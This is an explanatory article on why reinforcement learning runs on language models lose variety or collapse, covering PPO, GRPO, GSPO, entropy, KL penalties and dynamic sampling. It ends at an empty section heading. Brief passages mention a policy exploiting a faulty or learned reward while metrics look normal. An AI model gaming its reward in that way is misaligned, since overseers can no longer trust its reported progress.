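# Why reinforcement learning on language models becomes unstable, and dynamic sampling of prompts whose answers all get the same reward

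## How does reinforcement learning train a language model, and what counts as instability?

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then usually train it on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model answers a prompt, a program or a second model scores the answer, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The model is called a *policy* in this setting, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

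In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Mathematics and code can instead use a *verifiable reward*, where a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) credits R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, with showing that rewarding correct outcomes can lead a model to produce long step-by-step reasoning without worked reasoning examples to copy.

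Reinforcement learning runs on language models often go wrong. A model can improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of its gains. When all the sampled answers to a prompt get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt under the most common algorithms, even though generating the answers took computing time. *Dynamic sampling* discards such prompts and draws others until every prompt in the batch has answers that differ in score.

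### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The current policy writes several complete answers, called *rollouts*, to each prompt, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group* of size G. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, uses 512 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 answers of up to 20,480 tokens each. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm most of these systems build on, uses groups of 64.

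Sampling is the slowest stage because the model writes each answer one token at a time, while every later stage can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book based on runs with one or a few graphics processors (GPUs), attributes the large majority of each step's time to sampling. Engineers therefore usually use dedicated sampling software, which holds a copy of the model's weights and records the probability it assigned to each token it sampled.

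An automatic check then scores every rollout, typically 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The rollout's *advantage* is its score minus a *baseline*, which is roughly the expected score for that prompt. The training software runs the policy over the finished rollouts, calculates how each weight affects the probability of each token, and adjusts the weights to make tokens from rollouts with positive advantages more likely and tokens from rollouts with negative advantages less likely. It then copies the new weights to the sampling software, and the next step begins.

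Many recipes make several updates from each batch of rollouts because generating rollouts takes a lot of compute. *DeepSeekMath* makes one update per batch, while *DAPO* makes 16. By the sixteenth, the policy has moved away from the version that generated the answers. Practitioners call data *on-policy* if the current policy generated it and *off-policy* if an earlier version did. Many of the methods described below are meant to keep off-policy updates from harming training.

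### The policy gradient and its baseline

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, reduces the whole family of methods to one line. In the notation used here:

change in θ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the prompt, y for a sampled answer and πθ(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives that answer to that prompt. Moving the weights in the direction ∇θ log πθ(y | x) makes y more probable. A is the advantage. A positive A moves the weights in that direction, a negative A moves them in the opposite direction, and A = 0 leaves them unchanged. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so every token gets the same A, whether it was part of the decisive idea or of a mistake that the model later corrected.

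One could use the raw reward in place of A. The expected update would be the same, which looks surprising until one does the sum. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes the expected update by b times the average of ∇θ log πθ(y | x) over answers drawn from the policy. That average is

Σ πθ(y | x) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) = Σ ∇θ πθ(y | x) = ∇θ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The baseline drops out on average.

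Although the baseline cancels out on average, it does affect the update from any single batch, where it helps by reducing noise. If every answer to a prompt earns either 100 or 101, an update using raw rewards pushes up every sampled answer almost equally hard, and the chance involved in which answers were sampled hides the small difference between them. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 leaves only that difference. *BASIS* (2026) attributes less stable optimisation to the high variance of the raw estimator, and notes that both ways of getting an accurate baseline, training a second model to predict rewards or sampling many answers per prompt, take extra computation.

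The proof requires that the baseline for an answer not depend on that answer. The average score of a group breaks this rule because it includes the answer's own score. However, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that subtracting the full group average gives exactly the same update as subtracting the average of the *other* answers, multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, the factor is 7/8, which adjusting the learning rate can offset.

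### PPO: limiting how far one batch can move the policy

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm for early RLHF. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several updates from the same data, and had found that doing so naively often led to destructively large changes in the policy. Their objective, which training tries to maximise, is

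L(θ) = average over tokens of min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The *importance ratio* ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It equals 1 before the first update. The function clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any value outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint, where ε is commonly 0.2.

If a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.50 at sampling time, ρ reaches 1.2 when updates raise that probability to 0.60. Beyond that point the clipped term is constant, so the token's gradient is zero. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once ρ falls below 0.8. The min makes the limit one-sided, so if an update moves a token's probability the wrong way, the gradient stays nonzero and can reverse the change. Even with clipping, ρ can still move outside these limits because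 updates for other tokens change the same weights.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 meant a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the score was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of one task. The networks were tiny and the tasks were robot control, so the scores don't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

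PPO gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second model that predicts the expected reward. In language models, the critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because the reward normally arrives only at the last token, while the critic has to be accurate at every earlier token too. Wang and colleagues count four models held in memory in a full RLHF setup: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy.

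### GRPO: using the group as the baseline

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and measures each against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of the i-th rollout, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the G rewards in the group. Every token of rollout i gets the advantage Aᵢ. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped objective to each token, averages over the tokens of each answer, and averages those results over the group.

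Suppose G = 8 and three answers are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375. The standard deviation of eight such values is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The three positive advantages and the five negative ones cancel, as they must once the mean is gone. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

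The scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantages. *DAPO* scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which changes the mean to −0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.968, but the advantages are still +1.29 and −0.77. They do depend on how many answers were right. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

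If the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities, ρ is 1 in the first update after sampling and clipping has no effect. Each token in a correct answer of 500 tokens then has a weight of 1.29/(8 × 500), or about 0.0003, in the objective. A token in a correct answer of 5,000 tokens has a tenth of that weight.

Han and Hu show that the result about baselines can fail when the importance ratio is truncated or clipped. Adding a constant to every reward can then change the expected update, and a group-mean baseline applied token by token is generally biased. This bias comes from limiting the ratio, so it is largely absent when the policy stays close to the one that sampled the data.

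### The KL penalty, and why many recipes drop it

RLHF has traditionally held the policy near its starting point. It does so with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With the penalty, training maximises

average reward − β · KL(πθ ‖ πref)

where πref is the *reference policy*, normally a frozen copy of the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of moving away. Wang and colleagues derive the effect on the gradient: each answer's reward falls by β · log(πθ(y | x)/πref(y | x)). With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.09 of reward. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, token by token. GRPO puts it directly into the objective, so the advantages stay as computed above.

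The main reason for the KL penalty is that a learned reward model makes mistakes, and a policy under enough optimisation pressure will find them. A program that checks the final answer to a maths problem offers much less to exploit. *DAPO* leaves the penalty out on the grounds that a model that learns to reason at length ends up far from where it began, but the paper's ablation table has no entry for the KL term. *SAGE* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the penalty achieves stability by concentrating the policy on answers the reference model already favoured, which keeps correct but rare lines of reasoning out of reach. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to store and run the reference model.

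Some researchers still use a KL penalty. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, and a policy that changes too fast under this reward can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The paper's recipe keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference to the current policy, which limits how fast the policy changes while letting the total change grow. Verma also recommends a small penalty, after runs in which the reward rose while the policy drifted and held-out results fell. Whether the penalty helps seems to depend on how easily the policy can raise its reward without getting better at the task.

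### Four things people call instability

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, calls training stable when the reward and benchmark scores both improve steadily and the model's internal state changes smoothly. Other papers set a looser standard and call a run unstable only if it collapses. "Unstable" can refer to at least four different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

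The mildest form of instability is noisy progress, where the reward jumps from step to step but trends upward. The jumps occur because each batch contains different prompts and the sampling is random. *JustRL* (2025) reports a 4,000-step run on a small model in which the average reward rose from about −0.6 to +0.4 while other measures fluctuated within a stable range. This noise doesn't need fixing, but it makes comparisons less reliable because two runs of the same recipe can end at different scores. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses that spread between runs as its margin of error when judging whether a change had an effect.

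A plateau is a reward that has stopped rising, which is often how a healthy run ends. The same study fits an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, to the reward over the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run, and extrapolating the curve to 16,000 hours matches the actual reward. But a run can also level off too low. Zheng and colleagues found that dividing each answer's contribution by its length left training stable but lowered the final score. A run may also never start learning. In one of Verma's first attempts, the model could not solve any of the problems, so the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, which looks stable on a chart.

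Loss of variety is harder to see in the reward. The policy puts more and more of its probability on a few continuations until its answers to a prompt are nearly copies of one another. The usual measure is *entropy*, which for one next-token distribution is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token in the vocabulary. If two tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, H is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If one has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, H is 0.06. Training software averages H over all token positions in the rollouts. The first GRPO run described in *DAPO* showed entropy falling quickly and some groups with nearly identical answers, and it reached only 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. Many papers call this "entropy collapse". The name is unfortunate, since the reward may still be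 rising when it happens.

*Collapse* in the stricter sense is a large fall in reward or test accuracy from which the run does not recover. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) give a computable definition. Collapse occurs at a step if, within the next 50 steps, the reward drops below half its value at that step and stays there for at least 10 steps in a row. By that test, their runs on two models of about four billion parameters collapsed at around steps 160, 200, 360 and 600. They chose configurations that were prone to collapse, so these figures don't show how common it is. The definition also assumes positive rewards. On a scale from −1 to 1, the reward can be negative, and half of a negative reward is a higher reward. A collapse can waste a lot of compute. Zheng and colleagues put each update of their 30-billion-parameter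 model at five to six GPU-hours, so a run that collapses at step 500 has used at least 2,500 GPU-hours.

Entropy can rise or fall when a run collapses. It rose sharply in every setting that YSS and colleagues examined. When Zheng and colleagues removed a correction for differences between the sampling and training software, the run collapsed quickly and entropy fell sharply. Loss of variety and collapse are therefore separate failures that sometimes occur together, and raising entropy to restore variety could plausibly contribute to collapse.

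### What practitioners watch

The algorithm already computes the average training reward, but this is the metric most likely to mislead. It measures how well the model earns the reward on training prompts. Verma describes a run in which the average reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on problems kept out of training, is the measure closest to what people want to know. It is slow to measure, so the results come late, and the tests are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Research teams commonly sample 32 answers per problem and average the scores, which removes much of the random variation in the answers but doesn't correct for the choice of problems. Verma found that a ranking of models based on 36 test questions changed when the test grew to 500. A drop in accuracy can also be a measurement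 artefact, for instance when the evaluation software formats prompts differently from the training software.

Entropy often gives earlier warning. Verma calls it the most predictive signal and suggests stepping in when it stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. That threshold comes from one author's small-scale runs, and the healthy level varies widely. In *JustRL*, entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training with no ill effect, so a fall to 0.3 would have been alarming on that model but would not have crossed the 0.10 threshold. A lower limit also misses collapses in which entropy rises sharply, and an average over all tokens doesn't distinguish useful variety in the reasoning from gibberish.

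Answer length is easy to track but hard to interpret. It may grow because the model has learned to check its work or to pad its answers. Verma looks for length that keeps climbing after correctness has levelled off. Falling length can be just as ambiguous. In *JustRL*, length fell from 7,000 or 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 without a length penalty while the reward improved, but length would fall in much the same way if a policy had learned to give up early.

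The gradient norm is the overall size of the update computed from a batch, before any limit is applied. Spikes in the norm tend to come before a breakdown, and training software commonly scales down any gradient with a norm above 1.0. A very small norm is harder to interpret, because the model may have little left to learn from the prompts, or most groups in the batch may have had identical rewards. The norm also does not measure the direction of the update, so it can look normal while the policy is steadily learning to exploit a faulty reward.

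Some teams now also track the gap between the token probabilities that the sampling software and the training software compute from the same weights. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that this gap is often the earliest sign of a coming collapse, appearing before warning signs in entropy or the gradient norm.

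## Why do training runs lose variety or break down?

An engineer can see from falling entropy or a spike in the gradient norm that a run is in trouble, but these signs don't identify the cause. Researchers have blamed the update rule, the reuse of old rollouts, the reward and the format of the task. They supported a few of these explanations by changing one setting and watching the problem appear or go away. Other explanations are plausible but were inferred only from training curves.

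### Why rewarding correct answers narrows the policy

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually lowers entropy because the answers that a pretrained model gives the most probability are also, on the whole, the ones most likely to be correct. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the effect of one update. To a first approximation,

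change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a), π(a) · A(a) )

where a is a token or a whole answer, π(a) is its probability, A(a) is its advantage and η is the learning rate. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when the likely answers have the high advantages, and rises when rare answers have them. The derivation treats the score behind each probability as a separate adjustable number, whereas in a real model all the scores depend on shared weights.

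Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.325. If the likely answer is correct, its advantage is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, and the other answer's is −0.9. One large update (η = 1) raises the likely answer's probability to 0.915, and entropy falls to 0.291. If the rare answer is correct, an update of the same size lowers the likely answer's probability to 0.883, and entropy rises to 0.362. When a model is usually right, most of its updates are of the first kind, which lowers entropy.

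Cui and colleagues checked the formula in an on-policy GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The covariance and the measured drop in entropy followed very similar curves. The covariance was largest early in training and stayed positive throughout. It was higher for easy prompts than for hard ones.

The narrowing also compounds, because each update draws its samples from a policy that earlier updates have already narrowed, as *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out. Training can't reinforce a good answer that the policy never samples. An answer with probability 0.01 appears in about 15% of groups of 16 samples, and one with probability 0.001 appears in under 2%. Rewarding a rare correct answer does raise entropy, so *ENVS* overstates the problem when it says that policy-gradient training can't raise entropy without an explicit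 bonus for it.

### How clipping holds back rare tokens

PPO's clipping makes the narrowing worse. It caps the importance ratio at the same value for every token, so the probability a token can reach before it is clipped is proportional to its starting probability. *DAPO* gives an example with the usual cap of 1.2. A token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient becomes zero. For a token at 0.9 the limit is 1.08, which is above any possible probability, so clipping doesn't stop updates from pushing it to 0.999. In the paper's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

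Clip-Higher addresses this by raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. In one batch, the rare token's probability can then rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. This small difference compounds, because the limit is recalculated for each batch from the token's current probability. If every batch raised the token to its limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 16 batches instead of 22. The lower limit stays at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down to zero.

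Entropy was clearly higher with Clip-Higher than without it, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Adding Clip-Higher to a recipe that already ignored truncated answers raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%, a gain of less than one problem.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two clipping limits separately on mathematics. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower limit reduced it. Each comparison changed only one setting, so the results are good evidence that clipping itself affects entropy. The paper also finds that rewarding correct answers lowers entropy independently of clipping, and attributes this to training suppressing wrong lines of reasoning.

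### Does low entropy hold accuracy back?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. When they did nothing to protect entropy, validation accuracy R followed the entropy H closely:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. The formula implies that accuracy can't exceed b − a, its value when the policy's entropy is zero. It also implies that equal cuts in entropy add less accuracy as entropy falls. Cutting H from 1.0 to 0.9 adds 0.26a to accuracy, but cutting it from 0.1 to zero adds only 0.11a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

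Entropy fell almost to zero in these runs even though they filtered out prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong, so this filtering isn't enough to preserve variety.

The close fit doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau. In all these runs, entropy falls and accuracy rises, quickly at first and then slowly, so a curve with two free constants could fit well even if something else caused both changes. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, since different patterns have appeared in work with other models or off-policy data.

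Experiments that change entropy directly are more informative. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods for doing this. Clip-Cov drops the gradient for a small random selection of high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. Both kept entropy up and improved results in mathematics. Verma used Clip-Cov on an agent after several other attempts to control entropy had failed. Entropy then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, and accuracy on the simplest questions improved. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a GRPO run that had lost most of its entropy by about step 175, with its test score levelling off at around the same step. A run with the paper's own method, AEnt, kept improving.

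Other results fit less well with the idea that losing entropy hurts accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models of three and seven billion parameters and found that their ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on and still scored 61% and 71% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The best score on the larger model was 77%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which researchers deliberately minimised entropy and accuracy improved.

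Clip-Cov can fail too. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the larger model's Clip-Cov run dropped from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers grew until they hit the token limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The timing of the curves suggests that the run couldn't recover because nearly every answer failed, so nearly every group had identical rewards and provided almost no training signal. This doesn't explain what started the decline.

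Researchers understand fairly well why entropy falls, but they are less certain how the fall affects accuracy. A policy with almost no entropy is unlikely to find new solutions, but keeping entropy high doesn't guarantee new solutions or a stable run.

### Noisy importance ratios and GSPO

Reusing a batch for several updates creates a different problem, because the importance ratio then has to correct for off-policy data. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another, weighting each sample by its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. The errors cancel only over many samples, but GRPO has just one sampled token at each position in a rollout, so the correction there depends on a single ratio.

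An answer of 5,000 tokens has 5,000 of these noisy weights. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token's weight can be anything from 0 to 1.2 if the advantage is positive, and anything from 0.8 up if it is negative. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the noise builds up over long answers, clipping amplifies it, and the model can collapse as a result. In their experience, the collapse was often irreversible, even when they went back to an earlier checkpoint and carefully retuned the settings.

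Their algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

s = ( πθ(y | x) / πold(y | x) )^(1/|y|)

where πold is the policy that sampled the answer and |y| is the number of tokens in it. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a four-token answer has a positive advantage and its token ratios are 1.3, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. GRPO ignores the first token, which is over the limit, and weights the others by 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. GSPO gives all four tokens the weight 1.007, and its clipping keeps or drops the answer as a whole.

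Averaging over thousands of tokens keeps s very close to 1, so GSPO needs much tighter limits. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, which would exclude the four-token answer altogether. Even so, an answer of 1,000 tokens can become about 1.5 times as probable before it reaches the upper limit, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times.

The GSPO experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A small change in the weights can change which experts the router chooses, and this may make the token's probability jump. In this 48-layer model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same rollout were different after each update.

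The team's earlier fix, Routing Replay, records which experts the old policy used and makes the current policy use the same ones in the ratio calculation. GRPO trained normally with Routing Replay but not without it. That comparison changes only the routing, so it is direct evidence that shifting experts were destabilising GRPO on this model. However, Routing Replay takes extra memory and communication, and may limit what the model can learn.

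In the main comparison, both algorithms made four updates per batch. GRPO used Routing Replay and carefully tuned clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.27, while GSPO ran without Routing Replay. GSPO trained stably and scored higher for the same compute on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, even though the share of tokens it clipped was about a hundred times larger. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* found a similar difference on the same model early in training, when GSPO clipped about 15% of tokens and GRPO clipped 0.2%. In that paper's runs, the mismatch between sampling and training probabilities grew faster when token-level clipping was stricter, and it did not grow under GSPO.

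The main comparison doesn't show which part of GSPO helps, because it changes the ratio, the unit of clipping and the limits together. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested the ratio separately from the clipping. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with whole-answer clipping, once with the ratio as a weight and once without. The learning curves mostly overlapped, though the paper describes the experiment as preliminary. The benefit may therefore come from skipping whole answers that have drifted too far, rather than from the less noisy ratio. The mathematics also supports this explanation, because raising the ratio to the power 1/|y| makes it less noisy but means it is no longer the weight that importance sampling requires.

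*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO's single ratio hides differences between tokens, and that the tight limits GSPO often needs can slow learning. GSPO is still used for long tasks, where token-level noise can build up most. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a sequence of different tasks, uses it at every stage for that reason.

### Late collapse onto one strategy

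Some runs collapse late in training, whichever of these algorithms they use. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with either of two penalties for moving away from the starting policy. With every method, accuracy on AIME 2026 improved for a while and then dropped abruptly.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the policy losing all but one of its ways of solving a problem. An update that reinforces one answer also changes the probability of every other answer, by an amount that depends on how similar the two answers' gradients are. They define a *strategy* as a set of answers whose probabilities rise and fall together as a result. A strategy roughly matches what a person would call a method, although the definition doesn't refer to meaning. When they had another model label correct answers to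 MATH-500 problems by solution method, answers with the same method were much more strongly linked than answers with different methods.

In their account, strategies share a fixed amount of probability. Reinforcing one correct answer also raises the probability of others that use the same strategy, and the strategy that pulls ahead keeps gaining probability until the rest have almost none. They prove that GRPO, DAPO and GSPO concentrate probability on one strategy in this way, under certain conditions on the learning rate, the clipping limit and the length of the answers. They also prove that a policy needs a minimum number of usable strategies to sustain a given accuracy. They argue that collapse occurs when the number of usable strategies falls below that minimum.

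The theory gives a reason for policies to narrow, but it doesn't seem to explain why accuracy should then fall sharply, because the second theorem looks too weak. In the proof's simplified form, the minimum number of strategies across a test set of N problems is about 2 · N^P, where P is the accuracy. For 43% accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME, that is about nine strategies. The proof counts strategies separately for each problem, so a policy with one strategy per problem would still have 30, well above the minimum.

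It does usefully explain why a KL penalty fails to prevent the narrowing. With a penalty of strength β, the best achievable policy multiplies each strategy's original share by exp(R/β), where R is the strategy's reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If two strategies start with equal shares and their rewards differ by 0.1, their shares under this policy are 92% and 8% when β is 0.04.

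Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI), which compares the gradients of the rollouts in a group. It equals 1 when the gradients are unrelated and G when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the level in untrained runs. In a GRPO run, the index crossed that threshold early in training, long before its final surge and the fall in accuracy. The alarm can therefore show that narrowing has begun, but it gives little indication of when the run will fail.

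Their strongest evidence comes from Mesh Learning, a method meant to prevent the problem. A larger model first suggests four different methods for solving each training problem, and each suggestion gets its own group of rollouts. A penalty then holds back any strategy whose probability is growing faster than the others'. With Qwen3-4B, GRPO scored 43.3% on AIME 2026, both on its own and with the suggestions added. Adding the penalty as well raised the score to 56.7%, and the run stayed stable.

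That comparison shows that the balancing penalty matters and that the extra hints do not explain the gain. It is weaker evidence that lost strategies caused the original collapses, because the penalty could have steadied training in some other way. The account also doesn't cover GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question. The second theorem's assumptions fail there, and the paper acknowledges that concentrating on one strategy need not lead to collapse.

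### Corrupted control tokens in tool use

Tasks with a strict output format can also fail because the model puts control tokens in the wrong places. To use a tool such as a search engine or a calendar, a language model writes a request between control tokens. Software detects these tokens, runs the tool and returns the result. Another control token marks the end of the model's turn. If the model misplaces these tokens, the software can't read even a sensible request.

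In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of conversations that require several tool calls. A model earned a positive reward only if it completed the whole conversation correctly. Qwen2.5 often collapsed. Its reward fell suddenly, and its distance from the starting policy jumped and stayed high. Qwen3 was less unstable but improved little.

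Hao and colleagues sorted the outputs from different stages of training into four types: valid tool calls, ordinary replies, replies with stray control tokens, and complete failures. Early in training, Qwen2.5 kept tool calls and replies separate. Fragments of tool-call markup then began to appear in ordinary replies. By the end, most outputs were only a marker opening a tool call, followed immediately by the marker ending the turn. Hao and colleagues conclude that training had made certain control tokens far too probable. They also think the underlying skill survived, because models trained with GRPO alone held up relatively well when the test used a different tool-call format.

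The sequence of outputs shows how the collapse unfolded, but the cause is inferred from that sequence and the training curves. Testing whether the control tokens were responsible would require a run that limited the updates to those tokens and changed nothing else. It is also unclear why training would favour them.

Training on worked examples of tool use before reinforcement learning made the Qwen2.5 run smooth. Qwen3 still sometimes collapsed, though it reached a much higher score first. Alternating between worked examples and reinforcement learning improved stability further, but performance fell on unfamiliar formats and content. Worked examples both teach the format and raise the share of successful rollouts, so these results don't show which of the two effects helped.

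### Length penalties that trigger collapse

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens for problems that need far fewer, so developers add a reward for brevity. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied why this often leads to answers too short to contain the necessary reasoning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO for 1,200 steps, using groups of 16 answers. Correct answers received a reward of 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. Wrong answers received 0 minus a length-dependent term with weight β, which they varied between runs. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy and the average number of tokens per answer. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

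| Weight β on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first run) | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0 (second run) | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that even a very small length term on wrong answers makes training prone to collapse. All three runs with the term collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without it (β = 0). If the term made no difference and four of the five runs were going to collapse anyway, the run that didn't collapse would still be one of the β = 0 runs 40% of the time. Among the runs with the term, the one with the largest β also lasted longest. Their wider comparison of 11 reward designs supports the conclusion more strongly. Designs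 with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers consistently collapsed, while most of those that penalised only correct answers, or used a fixed length threshold, stayed stable.

The proposed mechanism depends on how GRPO scales rewards. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the reward gap between right and wrong dominates, and length has only a slight, steady influence. If every answer is wrong, only length separates their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the length penalty. For example, if a group consists of two wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens and longer answers are penalized, the shorter one gets an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, whether the penalty coefficient β is 0.1 or 0.0001. These are the same advantages they would get if one were right and the other wrong.

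Lee and colleagues prove that these advantages have a size of exactly 1 for two answers of different lengths, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9. This contradicts their description of the advantages as growing without limit as the lengths become more alike. The updates are of ordinary size but carry no information about correctness.

The formula for the runs in the table also contradicts the derivation, which assumes that a wrong answer loses reward as it gets longer. The formula's term for a wrong answer is −β(1 − ℓ/L), where ℓ is the answer's length and L is the maximum length. This term rises with ℓ, so a long wrong answer scores better than a short one. Either the formula contains a misprint, or these runs collapsed into short answers even though the term favoured long wrong ones.

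The bonus for short correct answers is a simpler possible cause, because all five runs had it. When all 16 answers in a group are correct, dividing by the standard deviation turns small differences in length into full-sized advantages in the same way. A model that starts near 89% on MATH-500 probably produces many such groups. Lee and colleagues give a version of this explanation for the collapse at β = 0. Their remedy, ACOER, applies the bonus only to correct answers and weakens it when accuracy drops. It cut answer length on MATH-500 by 62% and kept accuracy close to the original model's. Keeping the fixed bonus and discarding every group whose answers were all right or all wrong would test the mechanism more directly.

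## Can small numerical differences make a run collapse?

The sampling software and the training software each compute a probability for every sampled token. The two probabilities should be equal when the weights are the same, but they usually differ slightly. Engineers call this difference the *training-inference mismatch*. In several experiments, runs collapsed with this small mismatch and kept improving without it.

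### Why the same weights give different probabilities

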